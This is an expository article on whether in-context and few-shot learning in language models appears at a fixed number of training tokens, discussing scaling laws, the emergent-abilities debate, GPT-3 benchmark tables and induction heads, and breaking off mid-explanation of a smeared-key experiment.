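# Whether few-shot learning appears at a fixed number of training tokens, and the debate over emergent abilities in language models

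## The question and the measures it depends on

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Many of these models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the text, an ability known as few-shot learning. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a prompt whose three lines are "hello->bonjour", "thank you->merci" and "goodbye->". A capable model completes the last line with the French for "goodbye". The prompt contains no instruction to translate, and the model's weights don't change, so the examples alone must convey the task.

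Small or barely trained models fail at few-shot learning and large, well-trained ones succeed, so the ability must appear somewhere in between. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that a general measure of learning from context rises abruptly early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), in models of many different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and called them emergent. These findings raise the questions of whether few-shot learning appears after a set number of training tokens, and whether the sudden jumps are changes in the model or products of the way researchers score it.

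### Three claims that come apart

Discussions of these questions tend to combine three claims. An ability appears at a *fixed point* if every model gains it at the same value of some quantity, such as the number of training tokens. It appears *sharply* if performance goes from nothing to something over a small range of that quantity. It appears *unpredictably* if nobody could have used measurements on smaller models, or earlier in training, to predict where the change would occur. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) treats sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties of emergent abilities. That definition does not include a fixed point, and Wei and colleagues explicitly reject the idea. They write that the scale at which an ability first appears is "not an immutable property of the ability" and that better data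 might make it appear sooner.

In a toy case from Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, a hidden score grows slowly with scale $s$, as $z = k \log s + c$, and a test counts a success only when $z$ exceeds a pass mark $\tau$. The result flips from 0 to 1 at $s = e^{(\tau - c)/k}$, so the jump is sharp, but anyone who has measured $k$ and $c$ on small models can predict where it will come. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) offer a looser parallel in trained networks. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* argues that learning from context follows predictably from ordinary training, and its experiments on synthetic data still reproduce abrupt transitions. However, the theory predicts how much context should lower the model's error, which is not quite the same as predicting when a jump will occur.

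An ability can also emerge suddenly without doing so at a fixed point in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments in which abilities arrive abruptly but at random, varying with the network's random starting values and with the training step. Conversely, an ability could start to appear at a fixed point but develop slowly, if accuracy rose above chance at 2 billion tokens in every model and then climbed over the rest of training.

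### How training works, and how to count it

Training begins with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers also known as weights, hold random values. The training program feeds it sequences of text. At every position the network assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and the program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the true next tokens more probable. One such adjustment is an update. The batch size is the number of sequences behind one update, and the context length is the number of tokens in one sequence, so

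$$\text{tokens seen} = \text{updates} \times \text{batch size} \times \text{context length}.$$

For example, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained the Pythia suite, whose models have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, or 2,097,152 tokens. After 143,000 updates, each model had seen 299,892,736,000 tokens. This total includes repeated text, since half the suite trained on a deduplicated corpus of 207 billion tokens and went through it about one and a half times.

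Every Pythia model trains with the same batch size, so 1,000 updates always correspond to 2.1 billion tokens, but the number of tokens per update can differ between models in other suites. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The smallest model used 0.5 million tokens per update and the largest used 3.2 million. At those rates, the smallest needs about 600,000 updates to process 300 billion tokens and the largest needs about 94,000. If an ability appeared after the same number of updates in both, the largest model would have processed more than six times as many tokens by then.

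Researchers need checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, to see when an ability appeared. Pythia has 154 per model: one at the start, ten at updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth update. This spacing limits how well researchers can tell whether an ability appeared suddenly. Pythia has no checkpoints for the roughly one billion tokens between updates 512 and 1,000, and later gaps are twice as long.

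A checkpoint differs somewhat from the model that a shorter run would have produced, because training programs usually make smaller adjustments as the run proceeds, following a planned schedule. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model taken long before the end of its schedule predicts worse than one whose schedule was meant to end at that point. This difference alone can cause studies that follow a single run to disagree with studies that compare finished models.

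The remaining quantity is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reckon about two operations per parameter to pass one token forward through the network, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find the adjustments costs about twice as much again. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens seen, the total is

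$$C \approx 6ND.$$

For GPT-3 this comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The formula leaves out some operations, usually a small share, whose number grows with context length. Papers also differ in what they count as $N$. As *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains, Kaplan's group left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into vectors, while Hoffmann's group counted them. This hardly matters at GPT-3's size, but the "70-million" Pythia model has fewer than 19 million parameters without its embeddings, so for small models a threshold in parameters can move almost fourfold depending on which count is used.

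### Scaling laws

The pretraining loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the true next token, so lower is better. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the model gives the true token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69 nats. The loss rises to 2.30 nats if the probability is one tenth.

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how this loss falls as the model and its training grow. Kaplan and colleagues found power laws, in which each doubling of a resource multiplies the loss by the same factor. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and it goes on doing so over several orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and proposed a form that covers parameters and tokens together:

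$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

Here $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the last is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Researchers estimate the five constants by fitting the formula to finished runs. Both added losses shrink smoothly as $N$ and $D$ grow, with no threshold at any particular value. Reports of sudden abilities were therefore surprising, although an average over all tokens can improve smoothly even when performance on particular tasks jumps.

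The form of the equation has held up better than its first published constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the original plots and found that the published constants fit the data badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had added a bias. The stated uncertainties were also too narrow. They would have required over 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann's group probably ran fewer than 500. A corrected fit agreed with that group's two other estimation methods.

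Predicting the loss of new runs is a harder test of a formula than fitting existing ones. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the same formula predicted the loss of larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute between them and the fitted runs widened. A curve can therefore be smooth and still be hard to predict far ahead, which is another reason to distinguish sharpness from unpredictability.

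### Two meanings of in-context learning

In its narrow sense, which Brown and colleagues made familiar, "in-context learning" means few-shot learning. Researchers put worked examples before each test item (typically 10 to 100 in Brown and colleagues' work) and report few-shot accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. The result depends on the tasks, the number of examples, and sometimes the scoring rule. Exact match, for example, gives 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else, while the Brier score uses the squared error of the model's probabilities.

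In the broad sense, in-context learning is any use of earlier text to predict later text better without changing the weights. Examples include repeating a name from the previous paragraph and working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Lampinen and colleagues argue that any distribution of sequences in which context non-trivially lowers the loss elicits some kind of in-context learning. They see few-shot learning as a fairly narrow part of a wide spectrum.

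In-context learning in the broad sense can be measured with a single number by comparing a model's loss early and late in a text. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) define the token-loss difference as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. If the two losses are 3.0 and 2.5 nats, the difference is 0.5, which means the model gives the true token about 1.65 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one (taking the geometric mean). Olsson and colleagues originally defined the measure in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* with the subtraction reversed, so older plots may show improvement as a fall. Their choice of positions was somewhat arbitrary, but they report that other choices do not change their conclusions.

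The two measures could diverge. A sudden gain in copying repeated names would raise the token-loss difference a good deal but might not improve translation from examples. The difference also stays flat whenever the loss falls equally at both positions, no matter how much the model improves, so a plateau in it is not evidence that few-shot accuracy has stopped rising.

Yin and Steinhardt disabled attention heads in 12 models. These heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Few-shot accuracy fell substantially when they disabled the heads that encode which task the examples demonstrate. In the larger models, accuracy changed little when they disabled the heads that find and copy repeated text, if the task-encoding heads stayed intact. Disabling the copying heads affected the token-loss difference more than disabling the task-encoding heads did, at least in models above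 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size.

They conclude that much of the apparent contradiction in earlier work comes from treating the two measures as one. This matters for the fixed-point claim because the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens was found for the token-loss difference, and applying it to few-shot accuracy requires a further argument. Olsson's group reasonably expected the two measures to be correlated on average, but that would not mean they start to improve at the same point in training.

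### A threshold in what?

Zhao makes the general point formally. An ability is an average score,

$$A_s = \mathbb{E}\,[\,m(M_s, x, y)\,],$$

where $M_s$ is the model at scale or training stage $s$, the pairs $(x, y)$ are questions and answers from some chosen distribution, and $m$ is the scoring rule. A statement that the ability "emerges" is incomplete until all of these are on the table. The quantity $s$, the horizontal axis of the plot, is the one that people most often leave vague. It may be parameters, tokens, updates, compute or loss, and these put the same models in different places.

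| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen | Compute by 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |

DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla used almost the same amount of training compute, but Gopher has four times as many parameters and Chinchilla was trained on nearly five times as many tokens. If both have an ability that GPT-3 lacks, that would be consistent with a threshold in compute but not with one in parameters.

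Wei and colleagues plotted abilities against compute and parameters but not against tokens, because many model families train every size on the same amount of text. Brown and colleagues trained all their models on 300 billion tokens, so differences between the finished models cannot show whether an ability needs a set number of tokens. Families that follow Hoffmann's advice vary the number of tokens, but not independently of model size. If $a$ and $b$ in the scaling law are about equal, as fits tend to find, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute; *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this. Parameters, tokens and compute then all rise together, so a jump in ability partway up the family could be due to any of them.

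How sharp a change looks also depends on the axis. On a linear axis that runs to 300 billion tokens, a change that lasts from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens takes up less than 1% of the length and looks abrupt. On a logarithmic axis from Pythia's first update to its last, the same change takes up one of about 17 doublings and looks more gradual.

Some choices of axis are outright rivals. Take the two-variable law and ask how many tokens a model needs to reach a given loss $L^*$:

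$$D = \left(\frac{B}{L^* - E - A/N^{a}}\right)^{1/b}.$$

Larger models have a smaller $A/N^{a}$, so they need fewer tokens to reach $L^*$. A model so small that $A/N^{a}$ is at least $L^* - E$ never reaches it. An ability that appears at a fixed loss would therefore appear after fewer tokens in larger models, whereas one that appears at a fixed number of tokens would appear at a lower loss in larger models. The same ability cannot follow both patterns across a wide enough range of model sizes.

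## 2020 to 2022: few-shot learning in GPT-3 and the first lists of emergent abilities

### Eight models, one amount of text

The experiment that popularised few-shot learning is relevant to the question of training tokens because Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained all eight of their models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They tested every model on the same tasks with three kinds of prompt: few-shot, one-shot (a single worked example) and zero-shot (only an instruction).

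Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. Brown and colleagues tentatively suggested that larger models are better at learning from context. One of their clearest cases is LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Presenting it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with worked examples raised the largest model's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4% but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20%.

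The scores on three of their simpler tasks show the pattern at each model size. In the symbol task, the model must recover a word such as "succession" after a random character has been inserted between each letter and the next.

| Parameters | Symbol removal, few-shot (%) | 2-digit addition, zero-shot (%) | 2-digit addition, few-shot (%) | 3-digit addition, few-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
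| 350 million | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 760 million | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 6.6 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.0 | 2.5 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| 13 billion | 27.3 | 15.4 | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 67.2 | 76.9 | 100.0 | 80.4 |

On two-digit addition, including examples in the prompt raised accuracy by about one percentage point for the smallest model and 40 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model gained only 23 points, but it had no room left to improve. More examples did not always help. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 73% with one example and 55.5% with fifty.

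GPT-3 is unlikely to have simply memorised the sums it got right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17 of them. The model's wrong answers often came from mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

Every model in the table was trained on 300 billion tokens. That was enough for the largest model to add three-digit numbers fairly reliably, but nowhere near enough for a model one thirteenth its size. This rules out the strongest form of the fixed-point claim, that any model can do a task once it has seen a certain amount of text, whatever the model's size. It doesn't rule out a weaker form, that all eight models started to improve at the same token count and the larger ones then improved faster and further. These few-shot scores can't test the weaker form because they come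 from finished models, so they don't show when improvement began.

How sharply an ability appears as models grow also depends at least partly on the task. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, grew smoothly with size. On ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the seven smaller models stayed at chance (about 33%) and the largest reached 40% on the hardest round. No model could reverse the letters of a word.

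### Smooth averages, surprising tasks

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that this unevenness is general. Developers can predict a model's overall loss well from its size, data and compute, but not what it will be able to do on a specific task. The paper compares this to weather forecasting, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

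Any one task makes up a tiny part of the text that a model learns to predict. If one token in a million belongs to addition problems, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to zero, the average loss falls by 0.000005 nats, too little to notice on a scaling curve.

They give three examples. The first is the jump in GPT-3's three-digit addition. The second is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. GPT-3 showed a similar but smaller jump. The third is program synthesis, where Google's 68-billion-parameter model solved 6% of programming problems and its 138-billion-parameter model solved 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

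These changes are large, but the evidence that they are sharp is weaker. The Gopher models on the MMLU plots have 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. Accuracy could have climbed steadily across the 39-fold gap between the two largest models and produced the same plot. GPT-3's addition scores have a 13-fold gap between its two largest models. Program synthesis has the most closely spaced models of the three, but also the smallest change, at seven percentage points.

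Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, were mainly concerned with policy. They argued that companies keep building bigger models because predictable loss makes the investment safe. But since abilities can appear unexpectedly, a company may not know which harmful ones it is about to deploy. Some may go unnoticed even after training, until a user happens to try the right prompt.

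### Putting a number on a breakthrough

In the same year a large collaboration released BIG-Bench, a set of tasks designed to be beyond the models of the time. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author took part, it has 204 tasks and 450 contributors from 132 institutions. The collaboration proposed two measures for the shape of a task's curve, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates. Take the scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$ of a series of models in order of size, and let $I$ be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Then

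$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean of } (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median of } (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}.$$

A single large step raises the mean a lot but barely raises the median, so a curve that is flat and then jumps has low linearity and high breakthroughness. Eight models that improve in equal steps score 7 on both measures. GPT-3's three-digit addition, in the last column of the table above, has a linearity of 2.9 and a breakthroughness of 321. Symbol removal has a linearity of 4.1 and a breakthroughness of 28.

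The breakthroughness score of 321 is less impressive than it looks. The median step in that column is a quarter of a percentage point, or five questions out of 2,000, and if chance had doubled that step, the score would have halved. The formula also uses only the order of the models by size, so it counts the increase from 13 to 175 billion parameters as one step, the same as the increase from 6.7 to 13 billion.

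Performance on BIG-Bench tasks that rely on knowledge or memorisation tended to improve gradually. Sudden jumps came on tasks with several steps or components, and on tasks with what *Artificial Scientific Discovery* calls "brittle metrics". The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) adds that the jumps disappeared when the collaboration switched to metrics that give partial credit. The suspicion that scoring rules cause the jumps therefore dates back to the first attempts to measure them.

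### The 2022 definition and its cases

Wei and colleagues gave emergent abilities their usual name. They require that smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it, and they expect performance to stay near random up to some scale, then rise well above random. Requiring near-random performance at first excludes tasks like TriviaQA, on which larger models are simply better. Berti and colleagues call this the most used definition in the academic literature, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives it, while noting that other researchers dispute that the rise is sudden.

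To see how common such curves are, two of the authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Their published lists contain 67 emergent tasks, 58 that improved smoothly and 45 on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted no group, some because they had too few test questions. The sorting required judgement about what counts as "near-random", and the results don't always match BIG-Bench's own. Berti and colleagues report that identifying chemical elements scored high on breakthroughness, but Wei and colleagues list the periodic-elements task as smoothly increasing. Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in which kinds of task emerge. Arithmetic, the standard example, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks.

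They also collected cases from other papers and listed the scale at which each ability first appeared. Several of these cases involve LaMDA or PaLM, two families of Google models.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition with written working (after extra training) | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
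| Gain from chain-of-thought prompts on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 of the subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The thresholds span more than four orders of magnitude in compute, so models do not "become capable" at a single scale. If fixed thresholds exist, they differ between abilities.

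Chain-of-thought prompting, in the third row, means getting the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Wei and colleagues count such a technique as emergent if it has no effect, or does harm, until the model is large enough. With LaMDA, chain-of-thought prompts beat ordinary ones only at around 10²³ operations. Similarly, instruction tuning, which is extra training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped at 68 billion. Emergence in these cases refers to the difference between scores with and without the technique, so smaller models may still do fairly well on the task without it.

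The Word in Context task tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It is the paper's best illustration of unpredictability, because experts had commented on the task before any of these models succeeded at it. GPT-3 failed when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was its design, which reads text only from left to right. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Chinchilla, another left-to-right model, also failed. PaLM, which has the same basic design, failed at 62 billion parameters but succeeded at 540 billion. This shows that informed people guessed wrong, but not that the result was impossible to predict.

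Wei and colleagues do sometimes argue for the stronger conclusion. They write that emergent abilities are absent from small models and "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolating from them. This is true of extrapolating the score itself, since a flat score gives no sign of a later rise, but some other measurement on the small models might have given one.

### Their own doubts about the scoring

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" acknowledges that exact match could make a series of small improvements look like one jump, because it gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. To check for this, the paper measures the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence. On all six, the loss improved with scale even among the small models whose scores were still close to random, so these models were getting better at the tasks before their scores rose.

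Even so, they thought the scoring rule was at best an incomplete explanation, mainly because jumps also occur on classification tasks. In these tasks, which include MMLU and Word in Context, the model picks from a few options, so an answer can't be partly right. On three tasks that require written answers, the jump remained under every metric BIG-Bench provides, including those that give partial credit. This is hard to reconcile with the survey's account of jumps that vanished under partial credit, and probably means that the choice of task and partial-credit metric matters. They also note that a strict rule for scoring final answers can't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above random.

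The classification argument is serious but not conclusive. A multiple-choice question is still all-or-nothing, because the model scores only if it rates the right option above all the others. On the three classification tasks examined, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together as models grew, then separated at about the scale where accuracy took off. This describes the jump more precisely but doesn't explain why the separation happens at that scale. One of the three tasks also has only 32 questions, so four answers change the score by 12.5 percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues developed a full argument about metrics a year later.

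Wei and colleagues also report that there was no straightforward way to predict from the loss curves where an ability would emerge.

### Why the threshold moves

Wei and colleagues did not plot performance against training tokens, and for GPT-3 such a plot would show little. All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so they would fall on one vertical line, with accuracy on three-digit addition ranging from 0.2% to 80.4%. PaLM's three models would form another line at 780 billion tokens.

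Token counts vary within some model families, including Chinchilla and LaMDA. The LaMDA models were trained on between 132 billion and 674 billion tokens. On a BIG-Bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 rose above random at 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10²² operations, while LaMDA did so only at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. The next smaller LaMDA model, with 29 billion parameters, scored close to zero, although it used the same compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and had more than twice as many parameters. The two families therefore can't share a threshold in either parameters or compute.

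The LaMDA results can't show whether the 29-billion-parameter model failed because it had too few training tokens or too few parameters. It was trained on 132 billion tokens, less than half as many as GPT-3. The 68-billion-parameter model that succeeded was trained on 292 billion, but it also had more than twice as many parameters. The smaller GPT-3 models show that 300 billion tokens are not enough on their own. LaMDA and GPT-3 were also trained on different data, which could explain the whole difference between them.

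Wei and colleagues state that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed. Their example is a group of 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA perform near chance, while the 62-billion-parameter PaLM does better with fewer parameters and less compute than either. They suggest that the cause may be PaLM's training data, which contained more multilingual text and code than LaMDA's, or details of its design, such as splitting numbers into digits. PaLM was also trained on 2.6 times as many tokens as GPT-3. The threshold for instruction tuning fell within months, when another group obtained similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design.

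The model size needed to beat guessing has fallen furthest on MMLU. In 2022, models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists scores for more recent models. A 3-billion-parameter model that the French company Mistral released in 2025 scores 70.7%, well above the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had made a bigger jump than GPT-3. In Qwen2.5, a 2024 family from the Chinese company Alibaba, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scores 60.9% and the half-billion-parameter model scores 47.5%.

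These small models were trained on very large amounts of text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that every model in the next generation, including the smallest at 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5. If the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, its training took roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations. It matches Gopher's MMLU score with 1/187 of the parameters, but on that estimate it used about 60 times as many tokens and about a third of the compute. The threshold has therefore fallen much less in compute than in parameters.

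More text can evidently make up for a smaller model, at least on this exam. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the number of tokens, because the text has changed too. For example, Alibaba's later training data includes synthetic textbooks and question-and-answer material, which resembles an exam far more than an average web page does. A token threshold for MMLU would therefore have to specify the kind of text and the size of the model.

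## 2022: in-context learning appears between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens

In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which followed 34 models through training instead of comparing finished ones. The paper is the main source of the idea that in-context learning appears after a fixed number of training tokens. The models ranged from one-layer networks built for the study to a 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. Olsson and colleagues suggested that most of the abrupt rise in the token-loss difference comes from a simple mechanism called an induction head, though they were much more confident of this for small models than for large ones.

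### How an induction head works

All 34 models are transformers, which hold a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and revise it layer by layer. At each position, an attention head computes a *query* from that position's vector and compares it with a *key* computed from the vector at every position so far. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives to that position. The head then averages information from these positions, weighted by attention, and adds the result to the current vector.

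Take the text "Ada Lovelace met Babbage and Ada", with each word as one token. A model can predict "Lovelace" as the next word in two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "Lovelace" now also records that "Ada" came before it, and the vector at "Babbage" records "met".
2. In a later layer, the *induction head* forms a query at the second "Ada" that matches any position whose preceding token was "Ada". The vector at "Lovelace" fits, so the head attends there and raises the probability of "Lovelace" as the next word.

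The rule is that if A was followed by B earlier in the text, B becomes more likely after the next A. It applies to any A and B. The model doesn't need to have learned in training that "Lovelace" often follows "Ada", so the same heads can handle a name that never appeared in the training data.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account in two-layer models and described the results in a comment published with the paper. When his group replaced the previous-token head's attention with the exact rule "attend to the token before", they recovered 99% of the loss reduction that the head provides. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%. Letting the rule also match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The two-step account therefore describes the previous-token head almost perfectly and the induction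 head fairly well.

The mechanism needs two layers because the heads within one layer work in parallel. In the first layer, the key at "Lovelace" comes from a vector that contains nothing about "Ada", so no query can select it as the word that followed "Ada". A head in an earlier layer has to add that information first. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different version in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In that version, which also needs two heads in sequence, the earlier head finds the previous "Ada" and copies its position, and the later head attends to the position after it.

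A one-layer model could in principle do the task another way, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that it would have to be much larger. Their proof imagines that Alice holds a string of bits and Bob wants to know the bit at one position, which Alice doesn't know. If she can send only one message, it must be as long as the whole string. The proof turns this into an induction task by placing a marker before the bit Bob wants and repeating the marker at the end of the text. A one-layer transformer that solved the task would let Alice summarise her whole string in a few numbers per head, because each head outputs only a weighted average. Those numbers can't hold enough information unless the model is large. For a text of $n$ tokens,

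$$h \times m \times p \geq c\,n,$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the length of the vectors, $p$ the number of bits in each number and $c$ a constant. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay fixed while $p$ grows only like $\log n$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are still enough when the head has to match several preceding tokens instead of one.

The bound doesn't quite rule out induction in the one-layer models that Anthropic trained. They had 12 heads and vectors of length 768, and the product, 9,216, is more than their context length of 8,192 tokens. The proof shows that a model with two layers can be far smaller and still do the task. The evidence that the one-layer models never learned it comes from experiments.

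### The prefix-matching score

Researchers need an automatic way to find the heads that do induction in a model with hundreds of heads. They give the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, so a head that attends to the right place during the second copy must be using the first.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a compact formula for the *prefix-matching score*. If the random sequence has $n$ tokens and appears twice, the score of a head is

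$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha(i,\; i-n+1),$$

where $\alpha(i, j)$ is the share of its attention at position $i$ that the head gives to position $j$. The token at position $i$ last appeared at position $i-n$, so $i-n+1$ is the position just after that earlier appearance, where an induction head should attend.

For example, if the sequence is "x y z x y z", the correct targets from positions 4, 5 and 6 are positions 2, 3 and 4. A head that gives these targets 90%, 80% and 70% of its attention scores 0.8. Aoyama and colleagues usually use 50 random tokens repeated once, and a head that spread its attention evenly over such a sequence would score about 0.014. The original test in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* instead repeats 25 random tokens so that they appear four times, and averages over ten such sequences.

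An induction head must both attend to the right token and raise that token's probability. A separate copying score measures the second property on a scale from −1 to 1. Both criteria are needed because Anthropic's models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that attend to the right token but make it less likely.

### An abrupt change early in training

The token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats before the change and about 0.4 nats afterwards, where it stayed for the rest of training. More than three quarters of the final value formed within a window that Olsson and colleagues put at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the run for their large models.

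A difference of one nat in loss corresponds to a factor of $e$, or about 2.72, in probability. A difference of 0.15 nats means that the model gives the true token, on average (geometric mean), 1.16 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, and a difference of 0.4 nats means 1.49 times as much. Before the change, the loss largely stopped falling after about the 50th token of a text, so the next several hundred tokens did little to improve the model's predictions. After the change, the loss kept falling beyond that point.

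Induction heads formed in the same window. Prefix-matching scores rose abruptly from low levels in some heads. The overall loss curve, which normally flattens steadily as training goes on, also became steeper for a short time during this window, leaving a visible bump. The bump means that predictions changed on a good deal of ordinary text, because a rare skill like the arithmetic in Ganguli and colleagues' example would leave no visible mark on the curve.

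Olsson and colleagues compared the model's predictions before and after the window on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book. Most of the differences involved repeated text. The model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicted "Dursley" again, as an induction head would.

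The improvement was nearly the same size in every model with more than one layer, from tiny two-layer networks to the one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, and this gain cancels out in the token-loss difference. The researchers called the constancy of the difference "strange" and could not explain it.

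These results bear on the wider debate about emergence because the token-loss difference is continuous. It reflects any increase in the probability of the right token, so a scoring rule like exact match can't have produced the jump. The timing was also fairly regular across models, so although the ability appeared sharply, someone who had studied the small models could have roughly predicted when it would appear in a large one.

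### Evidence that induction heads cause the change

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear at the same time because a third change causes both. Olsson and colleagues plausibly suggest that at this point in training the model might learn to make heads in different layers work together in general. That would produce induction heads along with other, unidentified mechanisms that also use context. Three other kinds of evidence do not depend on timing.

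One-layer models never formed induction heads, showed no bump and gained little in-context learning. The explanation predicts this, but one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that one-layer models don't follow the same scaling laws, which the absence of induction heads might explain.

**Smeared keys.** A better test is to make induction possible in one layer and change nothing else. The researchers modified each head so that its key at position $j$ became a mixture of two keys:

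$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

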